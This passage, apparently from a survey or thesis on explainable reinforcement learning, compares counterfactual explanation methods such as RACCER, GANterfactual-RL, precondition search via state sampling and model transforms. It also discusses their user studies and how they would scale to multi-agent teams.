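| Reachability | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Fidelity | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Stochastic uncertainty | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

If the reachability scale runs up to the experiment's limit of 20 actions, RACCER's counterfactuals were about three actions away. GANterfactual-RL generates a state without a route to it, so Gajcin and Dusparic grew a tree from the real state and searched it for the generated one. When the generated state was missing, they assigned the worst score, 1, on all three route measures. GANterfactual-RL's scores were so close to 1 that the tree must have contained hardly any of the generated states. Some of the missing states may have been reachable by routes that the tree left out, but the gap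 between the two methods is too wide for this to explain much of it.

Frozen Lake also shows that a plausible state may be unreachable. Its plausibility check only requires the grid to contain an agent and a goal, so a state with the goal in a different place would pass even though the agent cannot move the goal.

RACCER's coverage is lower partly because some questions were about actions that the agent would never take in the given situation. For example, a well-trained GridWorld agent never has a reason to go left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. RACCER returned nothing for 123 of 500 questions in GridWorld, but 80 of these were of this kind. The other 43, or 8.6% of all questions, were real failures. In Frozen Lake, only 5 of the 400 questions were real failures. GANterfactual-RL always returned a state, but in about half of these states the agent would not have taken the action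 in question.

The evidence on poorly trained agents is less consistent. Gajcin and Dusparic expected GANterfactual-RL to perform poorly with them, because it learns from states sorted by the agent's choice of action, and erratic choices make the sorting less reliable. With agents that had received a tenth of the training, its plausibility in GridWorld fell from 76% to 47%, and its validity in Frozen Lake from 46% to 20%. But RACCER's coverage in Frozen Lake also fell, from 81% to 44%. When Gajcin repeated the comparison for the thesis, GANterfactual-RL's plausibility in GridWorld rose with the poorly trained agent, from 32% to 54%. Gajcin concludes that such agents do not necessarily make GANterfactual-RL's explanations worse.

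### Whether reachable states help people

Gajcin and Dusparic also recruited 153 people online for a study based on GridWorld, and 121 passed the attention checks. Of these, 63 saw counterfactuals from RACCER and 58 saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states, each with one counterfactual in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states shown without explanations.

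The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the other group 70.94%, a statistically significant difference. That is about one more correct answer per person, out of 20 predictions. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it can't show how much either method helped.

The study also does not establish that reachability caused the improvement. Gajcin and Dusparic selected examples with realistic counterfactuals, so impossible states probably don't explain the lower score of the group that saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals. Incorrect counterfactuals are a more likely explanation, because if the examples were typical of GANterfactual-RL's output, many showed states in which the agent would not have taken the action given in the caption. RACCER's states may have helped because they were correct, whether or not the agent could reach them.

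Participants also chose which of the two agents they would use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. One agent went around walls to save costs, and the other chopped through them to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, while guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant. As in Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man study, counterfactuals did not help people choose an agent. Gajcin suggests that explanations of single decisions may not be suited to conveying an agent's overall preferences.

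People rated RACCER's explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete, but their ratings for trustworthiness, reliability and actionability were not significantly higher. The actionability result is surprising because RACCER looks for states that are easy to reach. One possible reason is that the study's slides showed the counterfactual states but not how to reach them.

### Looking ahead and looking back

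RACCER's tree search only explores forward from the current state, and it returns a single counterfactual, which depends on the weights chosen for the loss. Gajcin therefore developed two variants that replace the tree search with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm.

In the thesis, NSGA-II starts with a population of 24 action sequences, each up to five actions long. In each generation it recombines and randomly alters them, replays the results in the simulator, and scores them on the three route measures separately. One sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The algorithm keeps the sequences that no other dominates, then fills the remaining places with the next best, preferring those that differ from the rest. After 25 generations, it returns all the valid counterfactuals that no other dominates, without requiring anyone to decide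 in advance how to weigh certainty against extra actions.

RACCER-Advance applies this search to the future, looking for actions that would lead from the present state to one where the agent chooses the foil. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for a different past that would have led to such a state. It measures distance by counting the actions from the first change onwards, so if the agent has taken five actions and Rewind alters the fourth, the distance is 2. Rewind can also attribute the agent's choice to luck. For instance, it might find that a farming agent would have recommended less water if the weather had been warmer.

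*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses the same algorithm for a different purpose. It starts from a failure and looks for small changes to the preceding actions that would have prevented it. The thesis distinguishes this kind of advice from an explanation of the policy. Someone who learns that a self-driving car would not have crashed at a lower speed still doesn't know why the agent drove so fast. The agent may have estimated the gap incorrectly or predicted that the car ahead would speed up.

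The fidelity measure is meant to ensure that RACCER's counterfactuals explain the agent's behavior, but the scores were low. No variant scored above 0.32 in any of four test environments, on the thesis's scale where 1 is best. Gajcin finds this unsurprising because reaching a state where the agent acts differently often requires actions the agent would not choose. Many of these counterfactuals therefore show what the agent would do after some of its actions had been chosen for it.

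The variants are much faster than the tree search. On the two small grids they took 3 to 7 seconds per question, against 27 and 44 for the tree search. On two larger tasks, motorway driving and running a farm, a single tree search could take an hour, so Gajcin tested only the variants there. They needed about eight minutes per question on the motorway and a minute and a half on the farm. On the farm, the variants found counterfactuals for only about a third of the questions, and repeating the actions led to the wanted decision about one time in four.

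### Moving bikes between stations

CitiBikes, the simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, is a harder test. At each step, the policy moves up to ten bikes from one station to another to prevent shortages. There are five stations, and the state has 38 features, including each station's stock, the weather and the type of day. Each action specifies a source, a destination and a number of bikes, so there are 250 possible actions, compared with seven in the farm.

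In the thesis, each question about CitiBikes named a target action from among the four that the policy used most. Advance and Rewind found a counterfactual for all 100 states tested, but always at the maximum distance of five actions and with a certainty of 0.00, so repeating those actions would almost never have led to the same decision. Gajcin suspects that the cause is the number of available actions, because the more actions a policy can choose from, the fewer states in which it chooses any particular one.

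In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues published EARL, a software library that contains GANterfactual-RL and all three versions of RACCER, and compared the four on the same simulator. From the 306 states encountered while running the policy, they selected the 100 where the best and worst actions differed most. Because the action space was so large, they did not fix a target action and counted any state in which the policy chose a different action as a counterfactual. This makes counterfactuals much easier to find. For example, a state in which the policy sends nine bikes instead of ten between the same two stations would count, even though it doesn't help a user understand why the policy didn't supply a different station.

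| Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER (tree search) | Advance | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Plausibility | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training beforehand | about 16 hours | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 s | 191.2 s | 34.8 s | 70.7 s |
| Proximity | 0.5671 | 0.5567 | 0.5666 | 0.5596 |
| Sparsity | 0.6879 | 0.3113 | 0.5700 | 0.5934 |

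Which method is faster overall depends on how many explanations someone needs. Sixteen hours of training is enough time for about 300 tree searches or 1,650 runs of Advance, so searching is quicker for a developer who wants to examine a few dozen decisions. An operator who wants an answer while the system is running may not be able to wait even the 35 seconds that one run of Advance takes.

The plausibility check had three rules: a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity, lend out more than its capacity, or have a shortage as large as its capacity. The search methods were bound to pass because the simulator produced their states. GANterfactual-RL had no such guarantee, and 82% of its states passed, although that figure may depend on the question asked. In the thesis, where its states had to lead to a particular action, only 39% were realistic.

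The four methods score almost the same on proximity, with the tree search last. The tree search does best on sparsity, but its score of 0.31 still means that about 12 of the 38 features changed, compared with about 26 for GANterfactual-RL. A user who compares the real state with any of these counterfactuals has to work out which of a dozen or more differences affected the decision, and some, such as a change in the weather, may be irrelevant. A reachable state can therefore still be hard to learn from. STACHE's states, by contrast, differ very little from the real state but may never occur.

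Gajcin and colleagues did not report reachability, fidelity or stochastic uncertainty, so the comparison does not show whether the poor distance and certainty scores in the thesis improve when any change of action counts. They also acknowledge that they did not test the explanations on users.

### Taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar

Reachable states can also show how an agent behaves in places it rarely visits. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) wanted to help people predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. An agent that always starts in the same room may take nearly the same route to its goal every time, so recordings of ordinary runs would not show how it behaves in other rooms.

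Frost and colleagues' method pauses the agent at a random point in a run. A second policy then steers it for a fixed number of steps to an unfamiliar part of the environment, where the agent's own policy takes over again. The user watches a video of what follows to see what the agent would do if it found itself there. They call the state at the handover a counterfactual state, but they do not require the agent to act differently in it. They steer the agent there with ordinary moves, rather than placing it there directly, because it is often hard to tell in advance which states are possible.

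They tested the method in a MiniGrid world of four connected rooms, with an agent that usually reached its goal from the room where it had trained and usually failed from another. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched ten videos. They then saw the agent in the room where it tended to fail and had to pick its real behaviour from three possible continuations. There were ten people in each of three groups:

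- Those who had seen the agent in unfamiliar places chose correctly 36.4% of the time.
- Those who had seen moments when the agent was most certain of its action chose correctly 14.6% of the time.
- Those who had seen randomly selected ordinary runs chose correctly 4% of the time.

Guessing would have given 33.3% accuracy. The first group did significantly better than the others, but mainly because the others did much worse than chance. One of the two wrong continuations showed an agent that always succeeded, and people who had watched only runs from the training room had little reason to expect failure. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Seeing the agent in unfamiliar places seems to have corrected this assumption without teaching people to recognise what the agent actually did.

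In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from each of the four rooms. They were right 69.0% of the time after watching videos from unfamiliar places, 64.1% after the moments of certainty and 63.2% after ordinary runs. The differences between the groups were not significant.

These results are weak given how favourable the conditions were. The world was simple enough for Frost and colleagues to program the second policy by hand, so that it covered all reachable places evenly. In a more complex environment, the policy would have to learn to explore and might miss the places that matter. The participants had also seen the agent in the same rooms on which they were later tested. Frost and colleagues think the videos might be more useful to developers, who know how such policies tend to behave and have time to study them.

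## Missing preconditions found by sampling states

Frost and colleagues moved an agent into unfamiliar states to see what its policy would do there. Trying an action in different states can also show what conditions must hold for the action to work. Sreedharan and colleagues use this method to explain why a user's plan fails, for example because the skull in Montezuma's Revenge stops the agent from walking left.

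The method does not use the policy. It treats the environment as a function $T(s, a)$ that returns either the next state or a failure state, $\bot$, if the action is impossible or breaks a hard rule. The user proposes a plan, called the foil, and the program runs it in a simulator until an action fails. This action is $a_{fail}$, and the state in which it fails is $s_{fail}$. If every action works but the plan misses the goal, the program adds a final action that works only in goal states, and this action becomes the one that fails.

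The explanation has to be in the user's own vocabulary, a list of yes-or-no concepts such as "the agent is on a ladder". If $\mathbb{C}(s)$ is the set of concepts that are true in state $s$, a concept $c$ explains the failure when

$$c \in \mathrm{prec}(a_{fail}) \setminus \mathbb{C}(s_{fail}),$$

that is, when the action needs $c$ and the state lacks it. Nobody gives the program the preconditions, so it has to infer them.

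### Striking out concepts

The basic search has one list of candidates, $H$, and a sampling budget, $\ell$.

1. Put every concept that is false in $s_{fail}$ into $H$. A concept that is true there can't be what was missing.
2. Sample a state $s$ near the agent's plan or the foil.
3. Try $a_{fail}$ in $s$. If it fails, leave $H$ unchanged.
4. If it works, strike out every candidate that is false in $s$, so that $H$ becomes $H \cap \mathbb{C}(s)$.
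5. If $H$ is now empty, stop and report that the vocabulary is incomplete.
6. Otherwise, go back to step 2 until the number of samples reaches $\ell$.
7. Return any concept still in $H$.

A precondition must hold in every state where the action works, so a concept can be ruled out if the action succeeds in even one state without it. Failed attempts can't rule out a concept, because the action may have failed for lack of something else.

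The samples come from random walks. Each walk starts in a state from the plan or the foil and takes random actions up to a set limit. This needs only a simulator that can return to states it has already visited. The samples stay close to the situation the user asked about, so the answer may not hold in distant parts of the game.

Sreedharan and colleagues built a version of Sokoban in which the player can push the box only after turning on a switch. A user who doesn't know this proposes pushing the box to the right immediately, and the push fails. Suppose that three of the user's concepts are false at that moment: the switch is on, there is a wall below the player, and the box is next to its target. Four samples might go as follows.

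| Sample | Switch on | Wall below | Box next to target | Push right | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | works | switch, wall |
| 2 | no | no | yes | fails | switch, wall |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | works | switch, wall |
| 4 | yes | no | no | works | switch |

The explanation is that the push failed because the switch was off. If sampling had stopped after three states, two candidates would have remained, and the program might have reported to the user that pushing requires a wall below the player. If the user had never mentioned the switch, the fourth sample would have left no candidates.

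The search assumes that an action needs all of its preconditions at once and that each is a concept that must be true. This still allows negations, such as "no skull on the left", and disjunctions, such as "the door is open or the agent has a key". The program can build these from the user's existing concepts, although each one adds another candidate to rule out.

### How sure the program can be

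The program uses a classifier, a small model trained on examples of states with and without a concept, to tell whether the concept is true in a state. In the basic search, a single classifier mistake can eliminate the true precondition. The classifiers for Montezuma's Revenge were 99.72% accurate on average. If errors are independent, a classifier with that accuracy has about a 24% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 states. Sreedharan and colleagues found that with some of the less accurate classifiers, the search eliminated the true precondition and ended with an empty list.

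Their full version therefore gives each candidate a probability. Let $p$ be the current probability that concept $c$ is a precondition, and $q$ the share of all sampled states in which $c$ is true. If the action works in a new state and $c$ is true there, then, leaving classifier errors aside, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

$$\frac{p}{p + q(1 - p)}.$$

A precondition is certain to be true in a successful state, while any other concept is true there with probability $q$. If $p$ starts at 0.5, one successful state raises it to 0.83 for a concept that is true a fifth of the time, but only to 0.53 for one that is true nine tenths of the time. When the classifier labels the concept absent, $p$ falls by an amount that depends on how reliable the classifier is. The program drops a candidate once its probability is below a threshold (0.01 in the experiments) and finally returns the most probable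 one.

The formula assumes that a concept that isn't a precondition is equally common in states where the action works and in states generally. This was nearly true in Sokoban, where the largest difference for any concept was 0.018. It would not be true of picking up a passenger in the taxi game, because passengers wait only at the four landmarks and every successful pick-up therefore happens at one. If the user's list included "the taxi is at a landmark" but not "the taxi is in the passenger's cell", no sample could rule out the landmark concept. If the taxi visits all 25 cells equally often, three successful pick-ups would raise the estimated probability that being at a landmark is a precondition from 0.5 to 0.996. The user might then drive to an empty landmark and fail again.

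An empty list therefore indicates that the vocabulary is incomplete, but a remaining candidate doesn't show that it is complete. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a version of the search that can stop as soon as one candidate remains, but only if the list of concepts is known to be exhaustive. In that case, the last candidate must be the precondition that was missing when the action failed.

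### Where the concepts come from

Asking the user for more concepts may produce many irrelevant ones. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) proposes prompting the user with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. It also says that a system with superhuman abilities may need concepts its users don't have, and would then have to teach users those concepts, as tutoring software does. PRESCA, a system described in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022), learns missing concepts from the user. It needs less feedback because it uses causal links between the new concept and ones it already has. However, it is designed to let users state preferences, not to explain failures.

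More recent planning systems try to work without a list of concepts from the user. In *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), language models suggest what each action requires and changes, and the system revises these suggestions based on the results of its plans. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns its yes-or-no facts from images, along with the classifiers that detect them, but a fact learned from images alone may not match anything the user has a word for.

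### When the user's plan works but costs more

If the foil succeeds but is more expensive than the agent's plan, there is no missing precondition to find. The program could list the cost of every step, but this would not tell the user why a step is expensive. Sreedharan and colleagues instead connect costs to concepts. For a set of concepts $K$ and an action $a$, they define

$$C^{abs}(K, a) = \min\{\,C(s, a) : K \subseteq \mathbb{C}(s)\,\},$$

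the lowest cost of taking $a$ in any state where all the concepts in $K$ are true. The action costs at least this much whenever those concepts hold, whatever else is going on.

The search then looks for concepts that make the foil's minimum cost higher than the cost of the agent's plan. At first it allows one concept per step. From the concepts true at each step, it picks the one that gives the highest minimum cost, then adds up these minimums. If the sum doesn't exceed the cost of the agent's plan, it allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on. If it still fails with the whole vocabulary, it reports that concepts are missing.

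In another Sokoban variant, pushing the box from a pink cell costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Suppose the agent's plan costs 12, and the user proposes a shorter plan of eight steps, two of which are pushes from pink cells. The single concept "on a pink cell" is enough to explain why the user's plan costs more. Each push made while that concept holds costs at least 10, so the user's plan costs at least 26.

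The program samples only some of the states, so the minimum it finds may be too high. A confidence calculation similar to the one for preconditions estimates how likely the minimum is to be correct.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the precondition search on four failing plans in Montezuma's Revenge and one in Sokoban, and the cost search on one plan in each of two Sokoban variants. Both searches found the expected explanation every time. This is encouraging, but the test was small and they wrote all the plans themselves. For Montezuma's Revenge they also chose the concepts, ten per screen plus the negation of each, so the list was certain to include the right answer.

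The Sokoban concepts are better evidence, because they came from graduate students who didn't know the research. After playing the game, six students supplied 25 different concepts for the switch variant, and seven supplied 38 for the pink-cell variant. The researchers kept 18 and 32, respectively, and added their negations. But they still had to write a script to detect each concept and collect examples of it. They collected around 200 positive examples per concept for Sokoban and about 600 for Montezuma's Revenge.

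Confidence in the correct precondition averaged only 0.50 for the three plans on the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, although the program had eliminated every other candidate well within the budget of 500 samples. It reached 0.86 for the fourth plan, on another screen. The preconditions on the first screen were absences, such as not being on a rope. These are almost always true, so by the formula above, seeing one in another successful state adds very little evidence. The program got these answers right by eliminating the alternatives, which is reliable only if the vocabulary contains the answer. The cost explanations had confidences above 0.99.

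In the first user study, 20 students compared the precondition explanations with a message that showed the failing state and said the action could not be carried out there. Nineteen found the precondition more useful. Another 20 compared the cost explanations with a list of what each step cost. The paper's main results say that 16 preferred the concept-based explanations, but its appendix says 14. The discrepancy matters because 16 out of 20 would be unlikely to arise by chance, while 14 easily could.

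The second study tested whether explanations helped people play. Students had three minutes to solve the Sokoban puzzle without being told about the switch. Whenever they tried an impossible action, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. The researchers kept only the 48 participants who confirmed that they had looked at the explanations.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
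|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The saliency maps always highlighted the switch, among other things, but people who saw them still had to work out what to do with it. The other group read a sentence saying that the switch had to be on, so it is unsurprising that the sentence helped more. A written hint that the switch mattered might have been a fairer comparison. The study also measured how well people understood the game, and they could have learned the rule about the switch without learning anything about how an agent plays.

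### One missing condition at a time

The search returns a single precondition even when the state lacks several. Sreedharan and colleagues justify this by citing Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event and usually pick out one or two causes. In some of the research Miller describes, people rated a combination of causes as the better explanation of a successful action, such as going to a restaurant because one is hungry and has money, but preferred a single cause for a failed action. Unmet preconditions also matter more to people when they explain why something did not happen.

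But Miller also describes an experiment with song recommendations in which correct but incomplete explanations were liked least and led to more requests for clarification. The students in the Sokoban and Montezuma study rated the precondition explanations an average of only 3.5 out of 5 for completeness, and some asked for more information, such as which actions would have worked in the failed state.

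The search also chooses which missing precondition to report by probability alone. People choose causes that are relevant to the listener, and according to Miller the most probable cause isn't always the best explanation. If an agent needs both a key and a lit torch to go through a door and has neither, both concepts will survive the sampling. The program will mention only one, so the user may fetch the key and fail again for lack of a torch. Listing all the survivors would not fully solve this, because some may be irrelevant concepts that the samples haven't yet ruled out.

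The search also stops at the first action that fails. This is one reason it did poorly when Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) extended it to joint states and joint actions in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*.

A yes-or-no concept also can't express how far off something was. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) study robots that stack cubes or drop balls into a container. They learn a causal model from simulations and search outwards from the failure for the closest state in which the model predicts success. The difference between the two states provides the explanation, for example that the robot placed the upper cube too high and too far to the right.

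### Changing the environment instead of the state

Sometimes the user's plan is possible, but the agent does something else. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu et al., 2022) explains this by altering the environment until the agent does what the user expected. In one example, a taxi drives to a fuel station before collecting its passenger. An observer who doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel expects it to go straight to the passenger. The method first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it. The taxi still goes to the fuel station, so the walls are not the reason. Next, the method removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi. This time the taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the need for fuel explains the detour.

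They call each such change a transform. Let $M$ be the original environment and $\tilde{\pi}$ the policy the observer expects, which may cover only some of the states. The program looks for a sequence of transforms $\vec{T}$ that solves

$$\min_{\vec{T}}\ d\bigl(M, \vec{T}(M)\bigr) \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi' \models \tilde{\pi},$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy the agent learns in the altered environment and $\pi' \models \tilde{\pi}$ means that it chooses the expected action wherever $\tilde{\pi}$ specifies one. In the experiments, the distance $d$ was the number of single changes.

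Besides removing a precondition, a transform can make an action's most likely result certain, ignore some of the action's effects, or hide a feature of the state. The method can therefore detect misunderstandings that the precondition search would miss. For example, a user may know all the rules of Frozen Lake and still not realise that the agent sometimes slips. However, somebody has to supply the transforms, and each must mean something to the user.

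The main drawback is the retraining. The program explores combinations of transforms in order of distance, and the agent has to learn a new policy for each one. With 20 possible changes, there are 1,350 combinations of up to three, the limit that Finkelstein and colleagues set. Training an agent in one of their environments took at least 600,000 episodes. They reduce the work in three ways:

- Retraining starts from the policy the agent already has.
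- It begins with the states that the transform directly affects and spreads outwards from there.
- The program tests related transforms as a group, such as removing all the walls at once. If the group makes no difference, it skips the individual transforms.

Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method in 12 environments, two of which had several agents. In one single-agent environment, the full search took more than seven times as long as the version with all three shortcuts. The faster version matched the expected policy in 84% of the relevant states in its worst single-agent environment, and its match rate fell by up to 10% in the environments with several agents. The match rates measure agreement between policies. The expected policies came from a planner with incomplete information, and no users took part, so the tests did not measure whether anyone understood the explanation.

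Retraining also changes what the explanation is about. The agent in the altered environment follows a new policy, so a match shows what the same learning method would produce under different rules. If the original taxi went to the fuel station because of an accident of training, retraining might remove the detour regardless of which rule the program had changed, and the program would wrongly identify that rule as the cause.

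Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, avoid retraining by altering a written description of the task. In one of their examples, a driver is at a coffee shop and the delivery truck is at a depot that the driver can't reach on foot, so no plan exists. The smallest change that makes delivery possible is to start the driver at the depot. Users can also ask what would have to change for at least one plan, or for every plan, to meet a requirement such as returning the truck to the depot. They prove that finding such a change is often about as hard computationally as finding a plan. But the method needs the complete rules of the task in logical form, which are seldom available for agents that learn by trial and error.

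## Joint states and joint actions

The methods so far explain a policy that picks one action in one state. A team fits this pattern if one treats it as a single agent whose actions each consist of one move per member. Boutilier (1996) took this view in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* to investigate how far single-agent planning and learning carry over to agents that share a goal. Under the same view, most of the explanation methods would still run on a team, but some would need far more computation than others, and it is no longer obvious what counts as a different action or a nearby state.

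### The team as one agent

Boutilier's model is the multi-agent Markov decision process. For $N$ agents, one can write it as

$$\bigl(X,\; A_1 \times \cdots \times A_N,\; P,\; R,\; \gamma\bigr), \qquad X \subseteq X_1 \times \cdots \times X_N .$$

$X_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s possible states, and $A_i$ is the set of its actions. $P$ gives the probability that a joint action moves the team from one joint state to another, and all agents receive the same reward $R$. Boggess and colleagues use a variant in which each robot has its own reward, which is positive only when that robot completes a task.

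A centralised policy reads the joint state $\mathbf{x}$ and picks the joint action. If it is deterministic, it has one component per agent,

$$\pi(\mathbf{x}) = (\pi_1(\mathbf{x}), \ldots, \pi_N(\mathbf{x})),$$

and each component reads the whole joint state. Ground robot 1 may therefore turn left because of where the aerial robot is.

A stochastic joint policy is harder to split up by agent. Suppose two robots both go left with probability 0.4, both go right with probability 0.3, and otherwise the first goes right and the second left. The first robot's normal action could defensibly be left, its part in the most probable joint action, or right, which it takes 60% of the time.

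Elashkin and Grumberg describe STACHE, their exact nearest-state search, as a method for Markov games, a standard model of decision-making by several agents. But their definition includes only one action set and one reward function, and they tested STACHE only on single-agent games. The algorithm would also work with a joint state and a deterministic centralised policy, because it only checks whether the policy's output has changed.

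### What each method would cost

Nobody appears to have published a nearest-state search, a tree search or an action-to-action translation for a joint policy. The closest work is Boggess and colleagues' extension of the precondition search and Finkelstein and colleagues' tests of their retraining method in two multi-agent environments. The estimates of computation below are therefore calculated from the methods' definitions, not measured, and assume that each agent has five actions and ten yes-or-no features.

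| Quantity | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to choose from | 5 | 625 |
| Action sequences of length three | 125 | 244,140,625 |
| Search rounds needed to cover those sequences | 31 | 391,251 |
| States that differ in exactly two features | 45 | 780 |
| States that differ in exactly three features | 120 | 9,880 |
| Domains for image translation | 5 | 625 |

Tree search grows fastest as agents are added. With $N$ agents and five actions each, there are $5^{Nk}$ sequences of $k$ joint actions, so at three steps each extra agent multiplies the number by 125. Gajcin and Dusparic's tree search, RACCER, runs for 300 rounds. With four agents, those rounds would add at least 187,500 states and take 1,875,000 replays. The tree would still be shallow, because if the program tries every branch once before returning to any, 300 rounds would explore a second step after fewer than half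 of the 625 joint actions.

The evolutionary variants don't have to try every action, so the computation they need may not grow as steeply. On the bike-sharing task, Gajcin and colleagues ran them with a population of 100 for 24 generations, or about 2,400 sequences per question. A search of that size could cover most of the 3,125 sequences of length five available to one agent with five actions, but four such agents have about 95 trillion joint sequences.

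RACCER's fidelity score would also need adjusting. If every agent follows its usual route, independently choosing each action with probability 0.9, the product of these probabilities over three steps is 0.73 for one agent and 0.28 for four. The team's route would look much less typical even though no agent had done anything unusual.

Nearest-state search grows more slowly. The number of states at distance $r$ is $\binom{10N}{r}$, so going from one agent to four multiplies the states at distance two by about 17. The search is manageable if the nearest counterfactual is close. Mapping the full robustness region is harder, because the region includes every combination of values for the features that the policy ignores. If it ignores half of them, the region has at least 32 states for one agent and 1,048,576 for four.

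GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues' image-translation method, needs enough examples of each action to balance its domains, which is difficult with joint actions. If each of four agents chooses its rarest action in 5% of half a million recorded states, that action has 25,000 examples for each agent. If the agents choose independently, the joint action in which all four make their rarest choice has only about three. Balancing the domains at about three states each would leave fewer than 2,000 of the half million states. Real teammates don't choose independently, so some joint actions would be more common than this and others would have no examples.

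A generator could instead receive a separate label for each agent, which would replace 625 domains with four labels of five values each. It would then have to generate states for combinations of actions that never occurred together in its training data. Removing redundant actions also helps more with a team than with a single agent. Huber and colleagues cut Pac-Man's actions from nine to five, and the same cut for four agents would reduce the joint actions from 6,561 to 625.

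The methods for explaining failed plans can also need much more computation when there are several agents. In the precondition search, only successful attempts rule out candidates. If a robot is in the right cell in one sampled state out of 25, 500 samples contain about 20 useful ones. If two robots must both be in the right cells and their positions are independent, the expected number of useful samples falls to 0.8. In the retraining method, one agent with 20 possible changes has 1,350 combinations of up to three changes. Four agents with 20 possible changes each would have 85,400, and the program might have to retrain the whole team for each combination.

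These totals treat a team as if its parts had no structure, and planning researchers found a way around that long ago. Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, also regard the team as one large decision process, but they approximate its value function as a sum of simpler terms. To see why this helps, suppose that each term depends on only two neighbouring agents:

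$$Q(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{a}) = Q_{12}(a_1, a_2) + Q_{23}(a_2, a_3) + Q_{34}(a_3, a_4).$$

For a given joint state, each term is a table of 25 numbers. A program can find agent 1's best reply to each action of agent 2, then agent 2's best choice for each action of agent 3, and so on along the chain. It examines 75 table entries, whereas a full list of joint actions would have 625. A counterfactual search could use the same shortcut if the policy had this form. But a neural network that takes the whole joint state as input may not have this form, and querying the policy alone wouldn't reveal whether it does.

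### Whose action has to change

With one agent, a different action is simply another action. With a team, a user who asks for an alternative joint state $\mathbf{x}'$ may want any of these:

- Any agent acts differently: $\pi(\mathbf{x}') \neq \pi(\mathbf{x})$.
- A named agent $i$ acts differently: $\pi_i(\mathbf{x}') \neq \pi_i(\mathbf{x})$.
- A group $C$ takes specified actions: $\pi_j(\mathbf{x}') = a'_j$ for every agent $j$ in $C$.

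Four agents with five actions each have 625 possible joint actions. Of these, 624 satisfy the first condition, 500 satisfy the second, and, if the group has two members, 25 satisfy the third.

The nearest states can differ as well. Suppose that only the positions of the three rescue robots may change, and that distance is the total number of cells moved. The aerial robot is one cell from the victim. Ground robot 1 is driving north along a corridor and will turn east after two more cells, then reach the victim after one more. Under this invented policy, a robot that reaches the victim alone waits, and the rescue starts when the aerial robot and ground robot 1 are both there. Ground robot 2 is far away, and small changes in its position don't affect any robot's action.

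| What the user wants to see | Nearest joint state | Cells moved |
|---|---|---|
| Any robot acts differently | The aerial robot is beside the victim and waits | 1 |
| Ground robot 1 acts differently | Ground robot 1 is at the corner and turns east | 2 |
| The aerial robot and ground robot 1 start the rescue | Both are beside the victim | 4 |

All three states are correct minimal counterfactuals, but somebody who asked why ground robot 1 is driving north learns nothing from the first. This will happen more often in larger teams. If $d_i$ is the distance to the nearest state in which agent $i$ acts differently, then the nearest state in which anyone does is at distance

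$$d_{any} = \min_i d_i .$$

Each extra agent gives the search another way to find a smallest change, so it may finish sooner, but the result is more likely to be about a robot other than the one in question. The bike-sharing test had a mild form of this problem because a change in any of the action's three parts was enough for a counterfactual.

A state in which a group takes specified actions is harder to find, since it must suit every member at once. It can't be nearer than the nearest state in which any one member takes its specified action. Still, people often want to ask about group actions. Boggess and colleagues (2022) let users ask when certain agents take certain actions. In the basic version of their method, a joint action matches if it contains those actions, whatever the other agents do, so users can leave most of the team out of the question. Boggess and colleagues wrote in 2023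 that having to spell out complete joint states and joint actions would be "tedious, if not impractical".

### One robot moved far, or several moved a little

Which of two alternative states is nearer to a team's real state can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose a search finds two alternatives for a team of four robots, one with a single robot four cells from its real position and the other with all four robots one cell from theirs. The total displacement is four cells in both, but the first changes the position of only one robot.

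| Measure | One robot, four cells | Four robots, one cell each |
|---|---|---|
| Total cells moved | 4 | 4 |
| Robots moved | 1 | 4 |
| Joint actions needed on open ground | 4 | 1 |

STACHE's distance, applied to the joint state, adds up the changes, so the two states would be equally distant. RACCER's reachability counts actions, so the second state would be closer because the robots move at the same time. The first is probably easier to learn from, because the user has only one robot to think about. After seeing the second, they can't tell which of the four moves made the difference.

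One way to express a preference is to charge extra for each robot that moves:

$$d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i(x_i, x'_i) + \lambda \,\bigl|\{\, i : x_i \neq x'_i \,\}\bigr| .$$

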